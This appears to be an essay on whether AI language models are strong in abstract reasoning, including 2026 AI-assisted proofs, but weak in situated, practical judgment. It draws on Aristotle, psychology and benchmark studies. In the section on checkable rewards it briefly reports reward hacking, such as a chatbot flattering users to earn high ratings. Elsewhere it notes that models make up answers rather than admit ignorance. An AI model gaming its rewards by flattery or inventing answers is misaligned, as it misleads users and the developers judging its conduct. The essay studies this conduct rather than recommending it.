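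Most of the results still await a full check. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify each step. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had such a proof. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reported that OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, and revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be right or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

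Even when a Lean proof is valid, people still have to check that it solves the intended problem and matches any accompanying paper. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues found that OpenAI's Lean proof for the fluid equations did not match the accompanying paper. Hansen nevertheless thought the Lean version solved the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026).

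The best-verified and most famous result is a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude and released it on 20 November. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean code. The maintainers of Lean and its main mathematics library checked that the formal statement correctly expressed the hypothesis, that the code compiled and proved exactly that statement, and that several independent programs accepted the proof. They declared full confidence in it in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

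Claude worked with Alpöge, a professional mathematician. But Alpöge, quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), said that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end and that he had not yet mastered much of the surrounding mathematics. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, according to Understanding AI.

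These results make the reversal claim much more plausible than it was in 2018. Because people's test scores share a general factor, one would expect a person who proved the Riemann Hypothesis to be able to manage a wedding. A model that could prove the hypothesis but not manage a wedding would have a very different pattern of abilities from an ordinary person's.

The evidence for the other half of the claim is older. Song and colleagues report that leading models did much worse than people on conversational tests of what others believe or want, and often gave contradictory moral judgments when researchers reworded the question. Most of the models in these studies are one or more generations behind those that produced the proofs. The same survey also found that advanced models struggled with abstract reasoning, such as working out a rule from a few examples. The older models were therefore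 weak at both abstract reasoning and situated judgment, and the newer ones have so far shown strength only in abstract reasoning. To establish a reversal, researchers would have to test the newest models on situated judgment, including how well they apply principles they can state and how they behave as agents.

### What text leaves out

One explanation for poor situated judgment is that people seldom write down what everyone present can see. A medical journal reports how well a vaccine works, but a nurse has no reason to write to her colleagues that the refrigerator beside them is broken. A model trained on text therefore learns much more about vaccines than about the condition of any one clinic. Song and colleagues describe a broader version of this explanation, in which models lack some basic mental skills because they learn passively from text, while people develop those skills by acting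 in the world and seeing what happens.

*Mean Articulation Machines* offers a reason models may neglect details even when somebody has recorded them. Training makes a model favor patterns that occur often in its text, so rare combinations have little influence on its output. A model's recommendations for a vaccination campaign would tend toward what people usually write about such campaigns, which suits a typical clinic but not one without reliable electricity.

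Written questions can also hide the need to notice that someone needs help. Berberich and Diepold imagine an elderly woman getting on a full bus. Deciding that someone should offer her a seat is easier than paying enough attention to see that she needs one, and a passenger who asks a chatbot whether to stand up has already noticed her need.

The main objection is that a lack of information is not a lack of judgment. A doctor who advised the clinic by letter would not know about the refrigerator either, and we would blame her judgment only if she should have asked. Users can describe their circumstances to a model, and developers can connect it to cameras and records. Texts such as novels, court rulings and medical case reports also contain many particulars. If a model has all the relevant facts about the clinic and still recommends the wrong strategy, missing information does not explain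 the failure.

*Mean Articulation Machines* also concludes from the argument about frequency that scientific breakthroughs are currently out of reach for language models. But Claude helped to find a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis when no text contained one. At least in mathematics, models can go well beyond what people usually write.

### Checkable rewards

Training with checkable rewards may explain the reversal. A program can grade thousands of attempts at a proof or a piece of code, but not advice about a quarrel between siblings, because the outcome may take years to emerge, people disagree about which outcomes are good, and nobody finds out what different advice would have done. Developers can ask people to rate the advice, but as Johnson and colleagues point out, an answer may please a human judge for the wrong reasons.

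Checkable rewards are the most convincing explanation of the models' strength in mathematics, but they also cast doubt on the reversal claim. If this explanation is right, models should do well wherever a computer can check the result, whether or not the task is abstract. Fixing a bug in one company's software requires attention to particulars, yet tests can often show whether the fix worked. Metaphysics is at least as abstract as mathematics, but no program can grade it. The important division would then be between tasks that engineers can score automatically and tasks that they cannot, which only partly overlaps with Aristotle's division between universals and particulars.

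One objection to this explanation is that training on mathematics might also improve judgment. A model that has learned to test its assumptions and abandon a failing approach could do the same when it gives advice. *Understanding AI* leaves open how far the intelligence behind the Riemann proof extends beyond mathematics and code.

Developers can also try to reward judgment directly. Berberich and Diepold proposed basing the rewards on other people's reactions, the machine's own reflection on what it did, and the example of morally excellent people. They thought machines might have to practise in realistic simulations, because the situations that matter most are rare and dangerous to stage. They also warned that a reward which only approximates good conduct leads to reward hacking, in which a system raises its score in ways its developers never intended. For example, a chatbot might get high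 ratings by flattering its users. So developers may be able to train judgment with rewards, but they would find it much harder to tell whether the training had worked.

### Living with the results

Turekian and colleagues attribute practical wisdom to repeated experience of uncertainty, feedback and consequences. A manager who hires the wrong person may have to work with them for years. A chatbot that recommended the same person usually gets no feedback on the outcome, because the conversation has ended. Even if the manager returns to complain, the underlying model does not change unless its developer later trains it on the complaint.

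Consequences could improve someone's judgment by providing information or a reason to be careful. A model can get information in other ways. Its training text describes the results of far more decisions than anyone could experience in one life, and models acting as agents also get some feedback as they work. The written accounts are an imperfect substitute, because people write more about disasters and triumphs than about ordinary results, and they often misunderstand the causes. But human advisers also miss much of the feedback on their advice.

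Having something at stake gives people a motive to check their work, but Aristotle thought that pleasure and pain could ruin their judgment about what to do. For a similar reason, courts don't allow judges to decide their own cases. A model that faces no consequences may well miss useful feedback about the people it advises, but it doesn't follow that an adviser has to suffer from its mistakes to judge well.

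### Monitoring one's own thinking

Johnson and colleagues give the most detailed explanation. They write, "If we lived in a textbook, we would not need wisdom", because every problem would have a correct answer and come with the information needed to find it. Wisdom is for problems that analysis cannot solve, such as those where the values involved have no common scale, nobody can list the possible outcomes, or the situation is unlike anything the person has faced before.

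People deal with such problems through rules of thumb and through stories about how events might unfold. These strategies can conflict. In one of the paper's examples, a world-class cardiologist could trust her own judgment or defer to a much more junior colleague who knows the patient's history better. To choose well, she needs metacognition, which means monitoring and controlling her own thinking. She has to recognize what she doesn't know, ask her colleague, and consider whether this patient is an exception to what the colleague knows. People also use metacognition to check the result and catch a strategy that has produced something absurd.

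Johnson and colleagues accept that models can sort mathematical problems by the method that would solve them, and that some can decide when to stop searching for an answer. But models often make up an answer when they should admit ignorance, and they misjudge their own abilities and the strength of their evidence. The researchers suggest that this happens because training usually scores a model's answer and ignores the reasoning behind it, and because a model produces text one fragment at a time without explicitly planning ahead. They propose training models to recognize when a situation calls for a strategy such as intellectual humility, and then to carry it out.

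The account leads back to Kant's regress, because a model with a strategy for choosing between strategies must still judge when to use that strategy. The account describes what good judgment involves in useful detail, but adding more strategies cannot replace judgment.

The proofs of 2026 are a more serious problem. Mathematicians working on a hard problem must notice when an approach is failing and decide what to try next. OpenAI said its model spent about 88 hours on the fluid equations before finding a solution, and a system without metacognition could hardly have used that time well. Johnson and colleagues last revised their paper in May 2025, and the failures they cite come from earlier models. They could reply that programs such as Lean do much of the monitoring in mathematics, whereas no similar program can detect that a model has misunderstood a family quarrel. That reply is reasonable,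 but it makes weak metacognition partly a result of where developers can provide checkable rewards, and less of an independent cause.

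## The view that language models lack theoretical wisdom too

The reversal claim treats success in mathematics as evidence of strength in abstraction generally. A critic can reject that inference and argue that language models lack theoretical wisdom as well as practical wisdom. The models would then be good at mathematics but lack the understanding of first principles that Aristotle ranked highest.

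### The child mathematician

Aristotle supplies the basis for this objection in *Prudence compared with political wisdom*, a chapter of Book 6. He asks why a child may become a mathematician but not a philosopher or a physicist. "Philosopher" here translates *sophos*, a person with theoretical wisdom, so the child he describes excels at mathematics but has neither theoretical nor practical wisdom.

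He suggests that the difference lies in where each subject's principles come from. Mathematical objects exist by abstraction. A geometer thinks about a triangle's shape and ignores its material, so a child can grasp what a triangle is from a definition and a drawing. The principles of philosophy and physics come from experience, which a child has not had. Children can repeat these principles, but they have no conviction about them and "merely use the proper language".

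If Aristotle is right, excellence in mathematics is not enough for theoretical wisdom. His explanation also suggests that a reasoner with no experience of the world could be brilliant at mathematics, but in physics and philosophy would say the right words without grasping what they meant.

The comparison between a child and a language model is imperfect. Aristotle offers his explanation as a question, and in the same chapter he says that young people become "wise in matters like these", meaning mathematics, but he probably uses "wise" in the looser sense in which Greeks called a sculptor wise. A more serious problem is that developers train a model on an enormous written record of other people's experience, which no child has read. The objection therefore depends on whether reading about experience can replace having it. Physicists today learn most of their principles from textbooks, though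 they also spend time in laboratories.

Science News' *Why large language models aren't headed toward humanlike understanding* made a similar point in 2024. Babies acquire concepts first and words later, whereas language models start with words and try to extract concepts from them. The article describes an experiment by computer scientists Melanie Mitchell and Martha Lewis. If "abcd" becomes "abce", most people say that "ijkl" should become "ijkm", and so did the models. But when Mitchell and Lewis rearranged the alphabet, people still did well and the GPT models they tested did worse. Mitchell thinks the core of understanding is "doing the right thing in a new situation". By her standard, researchers can test whether a model merely uses the proper language by giving it cases where the language alone doesn't help.

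### Potemkin understanding

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) developed this idea into a theory of what exams can show. An exam covers only a tiny fraction of the questions someone could ask about a concept, but it works for people because they misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. A student who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get the definition wrong and write haikus with the same fault, so a few well-chosen questions can expose the mistake.

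The researchers call such a set of questions a keystone. It is a smallest set that no person could answer correctly while misunderstanding the concept. Passing it also shows that a language model understands the concept, if models can misunderstand concepts only in the ways that people do. A model that passes the keystone and still has the concept wrong has what the researchers call potemkin understanding, after the fake villages supposedly built to impress visitors to the Russian countryside. If even one model has it, passing an exam that works for people does not guarantee that a model understands the concept.

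To look for examples, the team asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, including the haiku, the Nash equilibrium and the sunk cost fallacy. About 94% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to use the concepts in three ways:

- decide whether something was an example of the concept
- write an example that met certain conditions
- edit an example so that it fitted the concept or stopped fitting it.

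When models had defined a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the writing tasks and 40% of the editing tasks. They got about 27.5% of the yes-or-no decisions wrong, which the paper reports as 0.55 because it doubles the error rate so that 1 means guessing. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognized that it didn't rhyme.

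These results show an application gap, the difference between how often a model states a principle correctly and how often it applies the principle correctly to a case, but they don't show a single cause. In game theory, two of the models failed every writing task, but some of those tasks required a lot of calculation. One required a three-by-three payoff table with an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes (outcomes where nobody can do better unless somebody else does worse) and sometimes no repeated numbers. A person who understood Pareto optimality could easily make a mistake on the first attempt.

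In psychology the models did much better at writing examples, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no mistakes in writing or editing them. The models had more trouble deciding whether Reddit posts showed a particular bias, and got between 31% and 41% of those decisions wrong. The correct answers were the majority judgments of three psychologists, so a wrong answer doesn't necessarily mean that the model misunderstood the bias.

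Mancoridis and colleagues also assume that a person who can define a concept can use it. Kant's learned doctor is a counterexample. The researchers anticipated this problem and tried a harder test, in which models also had to classify some examples correctly. Even then, models were only modestly better at answering ten further questions. But a model that was right 90% of the time would get all ten right only about a third of the time. The paper gives no error rates for people, only examples of mistakes that the researchers believe nobody who understood the concept would make. It therefore shows that these models often misused concepts they could define, but not that people do so much less often.

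The researchers also tested whether models agree with themselves. They had each model produce something that was or wasn't an example of a concept, and later asked the same model which it was. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, removes the doubling from these results too and gives an overall disagreement rate of 11%. The rate was 32% for GPT-4o but 2% for o3-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models were generally more consistent, according to the critique. Such contradictions therefore seem to be a fault of particular models that developers can reduce.

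In a final test, each model wrote new questions on a topic, answered them and graded its own answers, some of which it had deliberately made wrong. About 31% of the time, the grade didn't match whether the model had meant the answer to be right or wrong, and o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o. Mancoridis and colleagues consider this a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model may also fail to notice its mistakes. However, the test also counts arithmetic slips and failed attempts to write a wrong answer, so it is better evidence of how often models make mistakes than of how often they misunderstand a concept.

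### The same gap in mathematics

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *CORE*, found an application gap in mathematics as well as the one in poetry and psychology, so Aristotle's distinction between mathematics and other subjects does not fully explain the gap. The researchers translated a Chinese algebra textbook by hand so that models were less likely to have seen its exercises in English. When GPT-4o failed an exercise because of a conceptual error, they asked it to describe the relevant concept, and in most cases it did so accurately.

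Their main example is the Rational Root Theorem. Under this theorem, if a fraction in lowest terms solves a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, the numerator divides the constant term and the denominator divides the leading coefficient. GPT-4o stated the theorem correctly but misjudged a problem in which the numerator and denominator were swapped. It had apparently matched the problem to a familiar pattern. Because the researchers examined only exercises that GPT-4o had failed, this check doesn't measure how common such mistakes were.

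They measured the problem more systematically in three small models. The models answered 1,110 multiple-choice questions about concepts in the textbook, then answered them again with the options in three other orders. Qwen2-Math-7B got 74% right in the original order and 46% right in all four orders. Some of this drop comes from random variation, because a model can give different answers to the same question. When the researchers counted only the most common answer to each question over many attempts, Qwen's score fell less, from 87% to 76%. The other two models still lost about 25 points, so the order of the options seems to have affected their answers. Science News' *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests* describes another study in which reordering the options affected the scores of 11 models.

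Gao and colleagues blame the gap partly on checkable rewards, because a reward for the final answer carries no information about which concept the model should have used or where. So they trained models on questions about the concepts. In one version, if all of a model's attempts at a question failed, it tried again with a short statement of the concept. Qwen2-Math-7B's score on the 140 textbook exercises rose from about 46% to as much as 56%, even though it wasn't given the statements during the test. That is a gain of only 13 exercises, but it suggests that better training can narrow the gap.

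### Evidence from inside the models

Testing a model's answers does not show how it reached them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by studying the computations inside a neural network. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) draw on this work in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* to argue that models do more than imitate patterns of words. They treat understanding as seeing connections, and distinguish three kinds of understanding.

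Conceptual understanding connects different descriptions of the same thing. Researchers found a pattern of activity in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When they amplified it, Claude claimed to be the bridge, so the pattern influenced what the model wrote. Understanding of the state of the world connects concepts into facts, including facts that change. A small model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello built an internal record of the board, and when researchers altered that record, the model's moves changed to match.

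The third kind, principled understanding, connects many facts through a principle that explains them, and it is the closest to theoretical wisdom. The main evidence is a small network that researchers trained to add numbers "modulo 113", which works like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours. On this clock 55 plus 71 is 13, because the sum is 126 and the count starts again after 113. The network first memorized the sums in its training data and failed on others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get nearly all the new sums right.

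The researchers found that the network was now representing each number as an angle on a circle, with 113 making a full turn. To add two numbers, it combined their angles, so a total above 113 wrapped around automatically. Using several circles at once helped it distinguish the right answer from its neighbours. Nobody had given it this method. The training had penalized large internal numbers, which favored replacing the memorized sums with something more compact.

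In Aristotle's terms, the network had gone from memorizing individual cases to learning a universal that also covered cases it was not trained on. But a person with that kind of knowledge could also teach it, while this network can only output numbers and so cannot state the principle it applies. GPT-4o had the opposite problem with the Rational Root Theorem, which it could state but failed to apply.

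Beckmann and Queloz describe large models as a "motley mix" of memorized answers, shortcuts and real principles, all running at once. To add 36 and 59, for example, Claude 3.5 combined a rough estimate of about 92 with separate mechanisms for the last digits to get 95. Sometimes a shortcut overrides a principle. Researchers have found mechanisms in language models that correctly check whether an argument is logically valid, but the models are still less likely to accept a valid argument when its premises are implausible.

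This picture undermines the claim that models have no understanding at all. It also plausibly explains potemkin understanding, since a model could define a concept through one mechanism and apply it through another. People use shortcuts too, but Beckmann and Queloz think people have a distinctive ability to override them and look for a few principles that explain a great deal. They conclude that correct answers from a model deserve less trust than the same answers from a person, because we can't tell from the model's answers whether it used a principle or a set of shortcuts.

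### Newer models

All the models in the potemkin study date from 2025 or earlier. Since then, language models have produced new mathematical results, many with Lean proofs. To prove something new, a model has to apply concepts in combinations that nobody has written down, which it can't do by repeating definitions. Proofs that pass Lean's checks are therefore strong evidence against potemkin understanding of the mathematics involved. They are weaker evidence about how often a model misapplies a concept, because the model can try again when Lean rejects an invalid step. By Aristotle's account, mathematics is also the one subject in which we should expect such success without wisdom.

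*PotARCin* (2026) applies the potemkin method to puzzles in which a hidden rule turns one grid into another. Five models had to write the rule as a computer program, then judge examples and produce their own. Even when a model's program was correct, the model's answers often contradicted it. Since the rules were new to the models, they could not have been reciting a definition from a textbook. Some contradictions may still be slips, as when a person who knows how to multiply gets a long multiplication wrong.

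Mechanics provides a different test, because someone who knows why a formula works should also know when it stops working. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) mixed sound problems with versions that had an impossible premise. One of the weaker models sometimes noted the flaw but calculated an answer anyway, such as the forces in a structure under a load that would already have made it collapse. Even among seven models that were very good at another set of problems, more than half of the missed premises were ones the model had never examined. But newer models rejected more of the impossible problems than older ones in all five designs tested.

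*Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 rejected all 38 flawed problems in two groups, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 rejected 35. Neither model objected to any of the 38 valid problems. Claude Fable 5.1 rejected only 15 of 20 flawed problems in one group. The best of these results are what one would expect from a model that understood the limits of its formulas, at least in a field with many worked examples to learn from.

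Recent models have done worse when researchers changed the laws of physics. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) covers three invented worlds, including one where force equals mass times velocity instead of mass times acceleration. Leading models passed every stage in 6 of 15 trials in the easiest world and in none of 15 in the hardest. In at least two-thirds of the trials that contained a mistake, the model failed to notice it. To do well, a model had to reason from an unfamiliar principle and resist the familiar one, so these failures fit Aristotle's description of a child who can repeat physics but is not a physicist. However, most people would also find it hard to set aside the physics they know.

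*Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026) distinguishes finding a law from predicting events. In a world with an altered law of drag, the model made accurate predictions in all five trials but recovered the law's unusual exponent in only one. With an altered law of gravity, it recovered the exponent in four of five trials but predicted the motion accurately over a long period in only one. In the drag trials, the model resembles Aristotle's person of experience, who knows what happens but not why. The gravity result may simply reflect how a small error in a law grows over a long prediction. Neither result is secure, because the researchers had attempted only 23 of their 60 planned trials.

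### Which parts of theoretical wisdom the models have

Aristotle's theoretical wisdom combines systematic knowledge with insight into first principles, and both must concern the highest objects. The case that language models have systematic knowledge is strongest in mathematics, where the newest models can prove results that no human had proved. Aristotle also requires a firm grasp of the starting points, and GPT-4o lacked such a grasp of the Rational Root Theorem. The newest models probably meet this condition in much of mathematics and some of engineering, since they can apply principles to new cases and often detect when a principle doesn't apply.

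The evidence for insight is weaker. The clock-arithmetic network shows that training can lead a network from cases to a principle, which is roughly what Aristotle meant by induction. But he thought insight grasps the starting points of a whole science, and a method for adding numbers is a much smaller achievement. Experiments with invented worlds come closer to testing insight, because the model has to find the basic laws itself, but the results are poor or too few to be conclusive. A model that proves an existing conjecture also starts from axioms and definitions that mathematicians have already chosen.

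None of these studies tests knowledge of the highest things. Researchers could ask a model about first causes, but philosophers don't agree on the answers, and someone who merely uses the proper language could write a fluent essay on the subject. To show conviction, a model would at least have to keep to a principle when the wording changed and accept its consequences in other subjects. Doing so would show that its views were consistent, but not that they were true.

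The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who credits language models with Aristotle's theoretical wisdom. It is weaker against a reversal claim about abstract reasoning, since a model can be far better than most people at mathematics without being wise. The objection also depends heavily on how theoretical wisdom is defined. Whitcomb doesn't require insight into first principles, so he could call a model wise about mathematics if it deeply understood the field. Grimm, however, denies that there is a separate theoretical wisdom.

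## The view that people show the same pattern

Someone could accept that language models are strong in abstraction and weak in situated judgment, but deny that this reverses the human pattern, since people can also be good at theory and bad in practice. On this view, a language model is like a gifted student who has read a great deal but has little experience of life.

### The young mathematician

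The comparison goes back to *The Intellectual Virtues*, the sixth book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Aristotle says that it is unclear how people should manage their own affairs. In support, he says that young people become good at geometry and mathematics, but people think that no young person has practical wisdom. He reasons that people learn about particulars through experience, which takes a long time to gain.

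A few lines later he describes two mistakes people can make when they deliberate. Someone may not know that all water that weighs heavy is bad, or that the water in front of them weighs heavy. A gifted student would tend to know the general truth but be wrong about the particular water.

The passage shows only that people can do well at mathematics without practical wisdom, which is less than the objection needs. Aristotle's model of practical wisdom was Pericles, and few adults would meet that standard. Ordinary situated judgment requires much less. A fifteen-year-old who is brilliant at geometry lacks practical wisdom too, but can usually tell when a guest wants to go home. A model that lacked only practical wisdom would therefore have a familiar human weakness, but one that misread situations most teenagers understand would be very unlike the gifted student.

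### Solomon's paradox

The reversal claim also assumes that most people judge situations well. Psychologists have found that people judge their own problems less well than other people's. *Exploring Solomon's Paradox* (Grossmann and Kross, 2014) names this pattern after the biblical king, who gave wise advice to visitors but managed his own life badly.

Their first experiment involved 104 University of Michigan students who were in relationships. Half imagined that their partner had slept with one of their close friends, and the others imagined this happening to a friend. They then answered questions about four aspects of wise reasoning: recognizing the limits of their knowledge, looking for a compromise, considering other people's perspectives, and seeing several ways the situation might develop. On a combined score, the students thinking about a friend did better by about one standard deviation,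 a large difference.

The second experiment tested a remedy on 120 students. Some thought about the problem using "I" and "me", while others used names and "he" or "she", even for themselves. Students who thought about their own problem in the first person again scored lower. Those who used their own names did about as well as students thinking about a friend.

The third experiment involved a different kind of betrayal and 469 adults, aged either 20 to 40 or 60 to 80. The gap appeared in both age groups, and the older adults reasoned no more wisely about their own conflicts than the younger ones. In earlier studies, older people had reasoned more wisely than younger people about strangers' conflicts. The result fits poorly with Aristotle's explanation, since about forty more years of experience don't seem to have helped people reason about their own conflicts.

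These scores measure how people say they reason, which may differ from how well they decide. One question asked how important it was to have more information. People usually know less about a friend's relationship than about their own, so a higher answer for the friend may have been accurate. It is also debatable whether looking for a compromise with an unfaithful partner shows greater wisdom.

Later studies used real conflicts and found smaller differences. Huynh, Oakes and colleagues (2017), in *The Wisdom in Virtue*, asked 267 students to recall a troubled relationship, either their own or a friend's, and to rate how useful various wise strategies would be. The average rating was 3.99 out of 5 for a friend's conflict and 3.70 for the student's own. In a second study, 356 adults rated both kinds of conflict, and the averages were 3.85 and 3.79, a difference that could easily have been chance.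 Xu, Zhang and Wang (2022), in *The Psychological Mechanisms Underlying Solomon's Paradox*, found a clearer gap among 399 adults, with averages of 3.73 and 3.50.

*Do bystanders always see more than the players?* (Lin, Zheng and Wang, 2023) combined 20 samples from six publications and found an average difference of about a third of a standard deviation. This means a randomly chosen person thinking about someone else's conflict would score higher than one thinking about their own about 59% of the time. The effect was roughly twice as large in samples of under 100 people as in bigger ones. The true effect may be smaller than the average, because small studies often get published only if they find something striking, and Lin and colleagues had too few studies to test for this.

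The gap may also depend on culture. In *Awe and Wise Reasoning* (2026), Cheng, Jia and colleagues report that it looked clearer among American participants than among Chinese participants. They suggest that people in China may feel a close friend's troubles more as their own, and so would have less distance from them.

Solomon's paradox is therefore probably real but modest, and it concerns only the difference between how wisely people reason about their own problems and about other people's. Someone who reasons a little less wisely about their own marriage than about a friend's may still judge both better than a model does. The paradox does affect which people to compare a model with. A model that gives advice is dealing with somebody else's problem, so it should be compared with a sensible friend rather than with the person in trouble.

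### What children learn first

Human development is also relevant to the gifted-student comparison. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget thought that children between about seven and eleven can reason logically about things they can see and handle, but start to reason systematically about abstract possibilities only at eleven or twelve. In one of his experiments with Bärbel Inhelder, children had to find out what makes a pendulum swing faster. They could change the length of the string, the weight, the height of release and the force of the push. Younger children often changed several things at once and so couldn't tell which had made the difference. Adolescents were more likely to change one thing at a time and discover that only the length mattered.

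Later psychologists showed that Piaget had underestimated young children. In a 1999 experiment by Gary Marcus and his colleagues, seven-month-old babies listened for two minutes to made-up sentences with a pattern such as "ga ti ga". They then paid more attention to sentences made only of new syllables when the pattern was different from the one they had heard. Since the syllables were new, the babies had learned something abstract. But no baby could state the pattern or use it to solve a problem, so Piaget's order still seems broadly right for the explicit reasoning that exams test.

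Many adults also continue to find concrete problems easier. In a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and people must decide which cards to turn over to check a rule such as "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". Most people get it wrong. In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox gave students in Florida an abstract version and a version with the same logical form about whether beer drinkers were old enough to drink. None of the students solved the abstract version, but about three-quarters solved the drinking version. A concrete version about travel did not help these students, however, so the drinking version was probably easier because they were familiar with people breaking rules about drinking.

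Together with Aristotle's remark, this evidence suggests that people usually acquire ordinary judgment first, then mathematics, and practical wisdom last, if at all. Both sides can therefore appeal to human development. GPT-4's trouble with false beliefs reversed the usual order, in which ordinary judgment comes before mathematics, while a model that lacks only practical wisdom follows the human order.

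### Principles before cases

People often hear a practical principle long before they need it. Parents tell children to think before they speak, and law students read about contracts years before they have a client. Like a model, the child and the student must then recognize when a principle they already know applies. This counts against another version of the reversal claim, which says that people learn by moving from cases to general truths and models learn the other way.

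Even experts on wisdom have this problem. Grossmann (2026), in *Wisdom is easier when it's someone else's problem*, writes that after two decades of research he still looks for ways to show that he is right. He will also walk five kilometres to the highest-rated coffee shop and arrive too hungry and tired to enjoy it, even though a good enough one was nearby. He doesn't think experience reliably fixes the problem, since some people repeat the same mistakes for decades.

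One man's account of himself proves little about people in general, but it isn't surprising. People can know a great deal of theory about practical matters and fail to use it. The direction of learning is therefore a weak contrast between people and models. People learn in both directions, and models also learn from the enormous number of cases in their training text.

### How well test scores predict work

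The best reply to the gifted-student view is that theoretical and practical ability usually go together in people, so a person with the models' supposed profile would be rare. Clever people who make foolish decisions could be exceptions.

The general factor, which the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed in 1904, appears in very different groups of people and sets of tests, and typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in scores. Most of these tests are fairly academic, though, so how well the scores predict performance at work is a better measure of whether abstract ability carries over into practice.

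For years the standard estimate of the correlation between test scores and job performance was 0.51, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Frank Schmidt and John Hunter published it in 1998, using hundreds of older studies. The average correlation in the raw data was only 0.28. Supervisors' ratings measure performance imperfectly, and correcting for this raised the figure to 0.36. A correction for range restriction then raised it to 0.51. Employers don't hire everyone who applies, so test scores may vary less among employees than among applicants, which would hide part of the relation.

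In *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (2022), Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argue that this last correction was far too large. Most of the studies had tested people who already had the job and had been hired without the test. Hiring by interview, for example, would greatly narrow the range of test scores only if interview results correlated strongly with test scores. The old correction required a correlation of at least 0.80, but the highest the researchers could find between test scores and any common hiring method was about 0.50. They therefore dropped the correction, added data from Europe, and arrived at an estimate of 0.31.

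The figure may be lower still for modern jobs. *Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) puts it at 0.22, based on 153 samples from this century with 40,740 people. But *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* defends correcting for range restriction in studies of current employees, and denies that the true correlation is much lower than previously thought.

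The size of the correlation matters a great deal. Suppose that test scores and job performance both follow a bell curve, and take the applicants who score two standard deviations above average, higher than about 98% of the others. With a correlation of 0.51, about 12% of them would be below-average workers. That share rises to about 26% with a correlation of 0.31, and to about 33% with 0.22. On the newer estimates, people who are excellent at tests and mediocre at the job are common, as we would expect on the gifted-student view.

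Yet the correlation is still positive, so poor performance should be rarer among people with more extreme talent. If the correlation stayed at 0.31 even for the highest test scores, about 6% of people with one-in-a-million scores would be below-average workers. This extrapolates well beyond the people anyone has studied, but it suggests that a person who could prove what no mathematician had proved, and who also judged ordinary situations worse than most people, would be unusual but possible.

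Job performance is also an imperfect measure of situated judgment, because it also depends on technical skill and effort, and supervisors can rate it unfairly. Sackett and colleagues found that structured interviews, in which employers ask all applicants the same prepared questions, had a correlation of 0.42 with job performance and predicted it better than ability tests. Tests of job knowledge had a correlation of 0.40. These results fit the modest version of Sternberg's idea, that academic tests miss much of what makes people good at their work.

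### The general factor in models

Models' scores on different tests are also positively correlated. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a late-2025 analysis by a research organisation that tracks AI progress, used data from an index of 39 benchmarks, or standard tests. It calculated the weighted sum of scores that accounted for the most variation between models. This sum captured about half of the variation, and all its weights were positive. A mock mathematics contest had a weight of 0.28, and SimpleBench, a set of trick questions about everyday situations, had a weight of 0.27. Models that were better at contest mathematics were generally better at the everyday questions too.

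A second dimension, which was only borderline significant, contrasted agentic tasks with vision and very hard mathematics. Models scored high on it if they were good at office work in a simulated company, operating a computer or building factories in a video game, relative to how well they understood videos or solved the hardest problems in the FrontierMath set. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude and the five lowest all came from OpenAI, so Epoch AI called the dimension "Claudiness".

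The dimension only loosely resembles Aristotle's distinction. It has practical tasks at one end and mathematics at the other, but understanding a video is hardly theoretical wisdom, and operating a computer doesn't take much insight into human goods. The dimension probably reflects Anthropic's focus on agents that write code. It also places the Claude models of the time at the practical end, which is the opposite of the reversal claim about language models.

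The meaning of the first dimension is less clear than its size. Epoch AI describes two possible explanations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well models do at tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are independent, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. If the contingent explanation is right, a high score in mathematics is little help in predicting how well a model does at a kind of judgment that no developer has worked on. Epoch AI takes the second dimension as slight evidence for this explanation.

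Progress over time also inflates the agreement between tests. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* gives a median correlation of 0.73 between models' rankings on different benchmarks, but some of these benchmarks compare a model from 2019 with one from 2025, and the newer model does better on almost everything. Similarly, a psychologist who tested five-year-olds together with adults would find that taller people know more words. Researchers also disagree about how many factors there are. According to *ADELE technical blog*, one analysis from 2023 found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while another from the same year found only one.

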